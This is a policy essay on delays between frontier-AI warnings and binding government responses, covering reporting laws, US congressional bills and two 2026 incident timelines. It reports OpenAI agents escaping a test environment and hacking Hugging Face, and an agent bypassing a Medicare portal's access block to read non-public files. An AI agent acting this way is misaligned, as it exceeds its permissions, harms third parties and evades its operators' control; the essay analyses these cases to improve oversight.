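# How fast governments respond to warnings about frontier AI, and how the response could be made faster

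## Warnings, responses and how the delay between them is measured

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In late 2026 that meant the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers with little human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Liu (2026), in an article about robots titled *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, treats this gap as a case of the older "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months," Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on AI policy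 under the former prime minister Keir Starmer, told The New York Times in September 2026.

Jones was talking about elapsed time, which one can measure by subtracting the date of a warning from the date of the government's response. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which dates to use.

A warning is a published or official statement, test result or incident report indicating that an AI system poses a serious risk. Developers issue some warnings about their own products. The Indian Express reported that in April 2026 Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Employees sometimes go further than their companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether some unreleased models can ever be safely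 released to the public. Warnings also come from outside testers, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Academic researchers publish warnings too, usually about where a trend leads rather than about one product.

AI incidents can also have victims outside the developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A victim may know that someone broke in without knowing that an AI system did it. Even a developer that knows what its system did may not know whom it harmed.

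A response is a government act that binds someone or changes what a developer does. Speeches and the introduction of bills do not count. Liu uses nearly the same definition, which also excludes public statements and preliminary consultations, but would count the opening of a formal regulatory review. That definition is broader, since a review can run for a long time before any company has to do anything.

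### Six stages

Between a dangerous event and a binding order there are six stages, and a government can lose time at any of them.

1. Event: an AI system does something dangerous, or becomes able to. The date is often vague. METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Nobody can name the day on which that happened.
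2. Discovery: the developer, a tester or a victim notices.
3. Notice to government: someone tells an official who can do something about it. This depends heavily on the companies, because, as Chatham House (2026) points out, they control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.
4. Verification: officials, or people they trust, establish the facts. METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, so a government that had only the public version would have had to take METR's word for a good deal.
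5. Decision: officials choose a measure, find a legal power for it (or ask the legislature for one) and sign.
6. Effect: the order starts to bind. This can be the same day or years later. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has since delayed some of its rules on high-risk uses.

The dates of the stages define five gaps, which add up to the full response time. The longest gap determines which reforms would help most. A faster legislature does not help if nobody has told the government about the risk, and mandatory incident reports do little if the government has no power to act on them.

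### Three routes to action

The quickest route is usually a power that already exists. With a pre-legislated power, the legislature has made its part of the decision in advance and set a trigger, the condition that must hold before officials may use the power. Officials can then skip the parliamentary part of the decision and, if the statute allows emergency orders, the wait before the order takes effect. They cannot skip notice, and they normally cannot skip verification, because somebody has to show that the trigger holds. But a legislature can set the trigger low enough (at reasonable suspicion, for example) that most of the fact-finding comes after the order. Jones thinks that Britain is not short of powers. Meakin-Durrant reports in *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’* that he said on the BBC in May 2026, "We do have the tools," and complained about how slowly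 government and Parliament work.

A new law can skip the early stages, because legislators who foresee a problem can act without waiting for an incident or a notice. The EU's AI Act was proposed in early 2021, some 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though legislators then had to revise the draft to cover the kind of system that ChatGPT made famous. But deciding on a law takes a very long time. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill in the United States needs 60 of 100 senators to get past the filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 senators and 290 representatives to override the veto. A testing bill that two members of the House drafted soon after the Mythos warning still hadn't received a vote five months later.

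In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that several federal AI provisions took more than a year from proposal to enactment. The longest took 664 days, but I would not rely on that figure because the provision concerns a research fellowship in hydrology at the National Weather Service.

 

A voluntary agreement between a government and a developer can skip the most steps. The company already knows what its system did, so it can act before officials have verified anything, and no legislature has to vote. But because no order takes effect, the agreement counts as a response only if the developer then does something differently, and the developer can usually withdraw.

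### Where the count starts and stops

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out a conclusion from an AISI letter to a parliamentary committee: AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He proposed an agreement among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Measured from that day, the delay was zero if a speech counts as a response. It will be about a year if only the agreement counts and the leaders sign it at their summit in November 2027, and Burnham conceded that this was too long to wait.

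The starting point matters just as much. A critic of the government will want to count from the event, which measures how long the public was exposed, and a minister from the day the notice arrived, which measures how long officials took. Both counts are legitimate. Liu separates them by calling the wait for reliable information "observational lag" and starting the count of "institutional lag" only at a verified signal.

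Well-known cases can show where delays occurred, but they are too biased a sample to support a typical figure. *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Those totals cover all kinds of AI, and many of the incidents presumably had nothing to do with frontier systems. Only a handful made the news, and journalists tend to pick cases in which a government did something dramatic or conspicuously failed to. They rarely cover warnings that officials ignored without any harm following, which hides how often waiting was the right choice. Incidents that nobody discovered have no start date from which to measure a delay. An average over enacted laws also leaves out the longest waits, because bills that never pass have no end date. Liu adds that a government can react quickly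 to everything it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of what is happening.

### The arithmetic of delay

A month of delay matters more the faster AI improves. Progress is usually measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time human experts need, used as a measure of difficulty, and not the time the model spends working. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time of these task lengths at roughly four months, down from seven. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/4) during a delay of d months.

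| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 5 months | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 256 | 64 | 11 |

The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 under the US export-control order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, and the House bill has been waiting for five months. The choice of doubling time hardly matters over 18 days but matters a great deal over two years, and estimates differ. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days using its older set of tasks, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons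 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The multiplier depends only on the doubling time, which is the less uncertain of the two.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Sixty-four times a 12-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation, to 768 hours, or more than four months of full-time human work.

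A model with a 64 times longer time horizon is not 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons are far shorter and grow more slowly on real research work. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that even on the benchmark, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

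Danger also depends on what the task is, who can use the model and what defences are in place. A short task, such as writing a working attack on a hospital's network, can do more harm than a month of ordinary programming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that safeguards may still work when a government is slow, because existing restrictions may already cover the new system or the developer may withhold it until an adequate response is ready. The multiplier is better read as a rough measure of how far the systems in use on the day an order takes effect have advanced beyond the one that officials examined.

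### The argument for responding faster

A constant doubling time is an assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives reasons to think that the doubling time could shorten, which would make delay more harmful. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

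AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. But ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The balance between these two effects is called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI research. If the underlying parameters are averaged, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months and improve software quality roughly 500-fold. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would improve about 14-fold in the same 17 months.

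The paper acknowledges the weaknesses of its stylised model, which assumes that AI systems do all of the research and ignores shortages of computing power and data. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The paper also judges that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. METR's later study of Anthropic attributed about 80% of the company's speed-up to AI use, though with great uncertainty, but Infobae notes that staff there still used the models mostly as assistants.

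The policy argument holds even if the explosion is unlikely, as long as it is possible. If progress can outrun normal policymaking, measures that governments start designing after the evidence arrives will come too late, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They suggest requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, which would bring forward discovery and notice. For the later stages, they propose ready-made options to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and emergency plans for scenarios such as a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it. They also want governments to speed up their own policy work by using AI safely. They acknowledge that such powers, if badly drafted, could let a government slow down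 every company except a favoured one.

Others think acting too quickly is the larger risk, because an order based on an early misreading of the evidence can halt useful work and cause harm, as the history of pandemic emergency powers shows. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI techlash is a test of leadership* criticises policymakers for resorting to "blunt, reactive" measures. Even Hung and colleagues, who worry about delay, accept that sound law takes careful deliberation.

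## How late governments learned of the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

The delays in two incidents in the summer of 2026 can be traced in unusual detail because the dates are public, and in one case the hours are too. In both incidents, OpenAI was running AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little or no human supervision. Nearly all of the delay before anyone took protective action in the Australian case, and most of it in the American case, came before any official knew that an OpenAI system was involved.

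### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* describes what happened next, based on accounts from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and people familiar with the investigation.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
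|---|---|---|
| 9 July (approx.) | An agent tries to leave its closed test environment | −2 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly | 5 |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find clues in their own logs | 7–8 |
| 20 July (approx.) | OpenAI knows that its agents did it; the two companies first speak | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |

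Law enforcement first heard of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had already reported the intrusion and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI probably first contacted the government between 18 and 23 July. A source told Business Standard that OpenAI had been in touch with US officials since learning of the breach (*OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*), and Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July.

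So the government knew of a crime within five days of its start, but an official with the power to suspend OpenAI's tests would not have known whom to address until about day nine, a week after the attack ended. Faster notice could hardly have stopped the attack, because the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August account, reported by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

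That account also contains an earlier date. By 26 May the models under test had reached the open internet, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed. This was 46 days before the attack and 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents were hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face credentials that its models found in May unrelated to the later breach, though it concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. (A spokeswoman had earlier complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' account without naming any. The May date comes from OpenAI itself.)

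### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, published aggregate figures through a statistics portal used mainly by researchers. In June OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After the portal blocked its access to some of the data, the agent found a way in and read non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the case using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days.

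| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Email to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Reading to confirming the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Confirmation to closing the portal | 15 September | Same day |

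(OpenAI's security team had documented the incident *by* 12 August. If it knew earlier, the first stage was shorter and the second longer.)

OpenAI might never have found the Medicare breach without the attack on Hugging Face. After that attack, it began reviewing its models' past behaviour across billions of test and training runs, and this review uncovered the breach. OpenAI then waited about a month before writing to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

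Services Australia opened the email on a Friday afternoon, began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5.26 that evening, and the portal went offline at 6, 88 days after the breach. Of those 88 days, 83 (94%) had passed before the email arrived, so handling it faster could have saved less than a week.

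The news took longer to move up through government than across it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute might have waited longer if a ministerial staffer had not suggested telling it "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem first. That order of work seems reasonable for an incident the agency rated low in impact, but news of a serious incident would have taken the same route.

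Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI's review found no sign that its agent had read patient records. However, until the portal closed, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it without an account or password.

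Closing the portal protected the government's own system but imposed no legal obligations on anyone. The parliamentary hearing on 6 October and the documents tabled on 23 November imposed none on OpenAI. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said the government would introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. Even on that schedule, the first binding act will come at least 113 days after the email, longer than OpenAI took to find and report the breach.

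### What a duty to report would have changed

The usual remedy for late notice is a law that requires developers to report incidents to a named authority within a fixed time. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for those reports.

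| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts when | the developer discovers the incident (or, for the 24 hours, the imminent risk) | the developer determines that an incident occurred | the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
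| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Suppose that each deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days earlier than the real email | Days after the breach |
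|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 | 55 |
| 2 days | 14 August | 27 | 56 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 | 59 |
| 10 days | 22 August | 19 | 64 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |

The strictest rule would have informed governments only two weeks earlier than the most lenient, because a deadline that runs from discovery does not cover the 54 days before it. A 15-day deadline that ran from the breach would have expired on 4 July, more than a month before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. A company could meet such a deadline only if it already monitored its agents closely. That may be an argument for requiring monitoring directly, since a discovery deadline alone gives developers a slight incentive not to look.

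The incident was almost certainly not reportable, although everything above assumes that it was. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" of four kinds: someone dies or is injured after a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stolen or tampered with; a catastrophic risk materialises; a loss of control causes death or injury; or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The bill text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent reading aggregate health statistics falls far below that threshold. New York's law, which was not yet in force, also aims at catastrophic harm. The EU code comes closest to covering the incident because it has a category for serious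 cybersecurity breaches, but it is hard to call an incident serious when the victim itself rated it low, and the victim was outside the EU.

The attack on Hugging Face did far more damage, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that state laws do not cover it either. If they had covered it, their deadlines would have made little difference, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after identifying its agents as the attackers.

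SB 53 also does not provide for sharing incident reports with foreign governments such as Australia's. Under its reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, California's attorney general or emergency office *may* pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's annual summary, first due in January 2027, is anonymised. OpenAI could therefore have met a 15-day reporting deadline in California while Services Australia continued to run a vulnerable portal.

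To work in a case like this, a reporting duty needs a lower trigger, such as any unauthorised access by a developer's agent to someone else's system, and it must require the developer to notify both the victim and the cyber authority in the victim's country. The obvious objection is that this would produce too many reports. OpenAI's review flagged activity on several Australian government sites, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the deputy prime minister's finding that the agent's visits to three others were entirely normal. If companies report whatever looks odd, most of what officials read will be harmless, and an inbox checked once a day will not be enough. A short first notice, with details to follow, would limit the burden, and SB 53 already lets a developer amend its report later.

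An even lower trigger for reporting would have made more difference. If OpenAI had been required to report the escape from its test environment that its staff had noticed by 26 May, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, nine days before the Medicare breach and 31 days before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether officials would have done anything useful with the report, but they could at least have asked OpenAI to search its logs, which is how it eventually found both incidents.

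OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", and the Medicare breach was not among the first six reports. The framework mainly governs publication, which governments do not always want. The tabled messages show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. It would have suited both sides better if OpenAI had notified the authorities confidentially within days and published later.

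### What Washington can detect

The weaknesses in these timelines were foreseeable. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined three hypothetical emergencies: a loss of control during automated AI research, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and an openly released model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For each, they asked whether the US government would find out, whether the information would reach senior officials, and whether they could act on it. This desk study could show where the system might fail, but not how often it would.

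Wasil and colleagues worried about detection because the first people to see a danger usually work at the company. President Biden's executive order on AI, then in force, required developers to report their plans to build powerful models and the results of safety tests, but if staff noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. They also pictured how escalation could fail: a junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to call, or might have a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. They found that officials had only recently begun to think about many of these scenarios, so there might be no plan for responding to a warning that did get through.

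They recommended regular government interviews with AI company staff, hotlines answered by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, inspectors based inside the companies, and a dedicated office to write response plans and run drills.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but the scheme is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the framework for the scheme without disclosing its contents. Sources told Axios that the final version has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. This is a large omission, since unreleased models did much of the damage at Hugging Face. A review in the last month before launch could also come too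 late, because the dangerous testing may already have happened.

Congress has also not defined what an incident is or who should investigate one, although two members of the House proposed a bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Axios's sources also say the framework does not specify which models it covers, and one of them described the working definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

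A hotline with trained staff, the cheapest of Wasil and colleagues' proposals, would have saved little time in July. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, and on 16 July it said publicly that the attacker was an AI agent. An official who understood what that implied could have asked every large developer that day to check its logs, but OpenAI's staff found the clues two or three days later anyway. More time was lost in the 46 days between OpenAI first noticing the problem and the attack. Inspectors inside the company, or a duty to report failed containment, would have had a better chance than a hotline of shortening that period.

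## Congress after Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack

Officials learned late about OpenAI's two incidents, but the risks of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview were public by April 2026, when Anthropic warned of a possible "reckoning" in cybersecurity. By early December, at least seven months later, Congress had passed no law in response.

Some members were alarmed from the start. The Indian Express reports that on the day Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, read the warning, she crossed the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and that the two quickly drafted a bill. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Senator Mark Warner wasn't sure that every AI company would have been as responsible about the timing of a release.

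| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic publishes its warning; Trahan and Obernolte start drafting |
| 4 June | They release a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act |
| 23 July | They introduce its safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| Mid-September | The House breaks until after the midterm election |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised version |
| 3 January 2027 | A new Congress convenes, and bills that have not passed lapse |

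An American bill normally must pass a committee and then the full chamber, in one house and then the other, before it goes to the president. The FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote of the full House by early December.

### Seven weeks of revision

A discussion draft lets interest groups object before there is a formal bill. The June draft also covered worker training, cybersecurity and research (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two technology trade groups supported it. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, attacked it for blocking state laws on AI development. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

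The sponsors took 49 days to respond, and the revised bill was better. The June draft's main duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained a frontier model without being subject to them. The July bill covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for bigger companies. Its limits on state law are also narrower. Rep. Lori Trahan's office publicized Public Knowledge's change of mind about the bill in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

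Under the bill, developers would have to publish reports on what their models can do and notify a new under secretary of commerce of critical safety incidents. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The largest companies would also need outside audits, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

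The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is timestamped 22 July, the morning after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the escape in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors could introduce a detailed bill two days after the news because they had been working on it since the spring.

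### Committees and the calendar

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors broke it up. The House Science Committee cleared eleven of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had still not had a hearing. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

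Committee chairs choose which bills get a hearing, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls which ones get a vote. Members can bypass both with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, and the bill must have spent 30 legislative days in committee, not counting days of recess. A bill introduced in late July of an election year would have struggled to qualify before December.

Johnson could also have kept the House in session. It had only the week of 14 September before a break that lasted until after the 3 November election (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the break and hold votes on AI safeguards. That would have given the House more than six extra weeks, but it might not have led to a law, because some members told Trahan that they would rather deal with such a technical subject after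 the election. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

After an election, the outgoing Congress can still move fast if its leaders want to. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) describes the passage of a bill of nearly 500 pages on permits for energy projects. The Senate voted to cut off debate on 9 November and passed the bill on 19 November. The House passed it on 1 December, 22 days after the first vote. A standoff took up about ten of those days, as two senators from Oregon withheld their consent to a schedule for amendments. President Trump had said he would sign the bill, but no one could promise that he would sign the FRONTIER Act.

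Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors can reuse the text but will have to restart the committee stage.

Some Democrats want to solve the committee problem by adding a select committee on AI. Hickenlooper (2026), a senator from Colorado, proposed one in a letter to his party's leaders on 19 November, writing that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, thinks that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming Democratic chairs are also lobbying against such a committee. Hickenlooper's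 committee would only complement the existing ones, so bills would presumably still need the existing committees' approval. A new committee would save time only if it took over that job, which the chairs are trying to prevent.

### The dispute over state law

Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, has lost the bill more support than any of its safety rules. The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In response, 203 state legislators signed a letter asking Congress to remove that clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The July bill limits preemption to new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That still covers much of what California's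 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum standard. State laws that protect the public better would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. Someone would have to decide which state laws are stronger, and the courts could take years to do it.

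The industry instead wants a federal law that preempts state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue, but the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The count of state laws is better evidence than this estimate that a company working in fifty states faces a real nuisance.

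A deal is possible in principle, because the industry and the White House want uniform rules and safety advocates want federal duties. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, described the main objection to an earlier attempt as "you can't preempt something with nothing". The floor should please the Democrats who will run the next House, but it removes much of what Republicans and the industry would get from such a deal, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. If Trahan and her colleagues found a version of preemption that both parties could accept, they could settle this faster than any change to the rules of Congress would.

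Waiting makes such a deal harder, because states keep passing laws and each new law gives its sponsors something to defend. The White House has tried to stop some of these laws. In February it told the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill, which then died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

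It is hard to say how much lobbying has delayed the bill. The Indian Express describes intense corporate lobbying while members argued over details and revised the bill several times. But Public Knowledge also lobbied for changes in June, and those revisions improved the bill.

### What the new Congress could pass

The Democrats won the midterm elections by a wide margin. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats against 173 for the Republicans, with three seats not in the count, and 56 Senate seats against 44. If every Democrat supports a bill and everyone votes, these are the Republican votes it needs:

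| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25% |

Winning the votes of four Republican senators looks possible. Wiblin names three who have led the push for action on AI (Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn), and Cruz has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. A Senate majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule by changing how the chamber applies its rules, but the president's veto would then only come sooner.

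Congress would probably struggle to reach the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Even the permitting bill, which the president supported, fell short of that in both chambers, with votes of 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House. The threat of a veto therefore affects a bill before anyone votes on it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this as a chance for light regulation that deals with the main concerns. Wiblin fears that a bill weakened enough to survive a veto would not be especially useful.

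Both could be right about different measures. Wiblin thinks rules against the theft of model weights could win 70 or more votes in the Senate. He also sees signs of large majorities for kill switches, whistleblower protection and incident reports to Congress, but not for rules that would slow the AI race. By his estimate, Congress can require earlier notice to officials well before it can give them much power to act on it.

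Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days. He also supported a faster route to the Senate floor for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). These bills would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, so the route would help only bills with enough Senate support to override a veto. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote on 1 December. Schumer's office has promised to "hit the ground running in January" on AI but has not given a deadline.

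### Must-pass bills

The annual defence bill is harder for a president to veto than a separate AI bill because the armed forces rely on it. Legislators therefore attach measures that might not pass alone to such "must-pass" bills. Supporters of preemption tried this in 2025 with a budget bill and then with the defence bill for 2026, but failed both times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove preemption from the budget bill. The 2026 defence law did include rules on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

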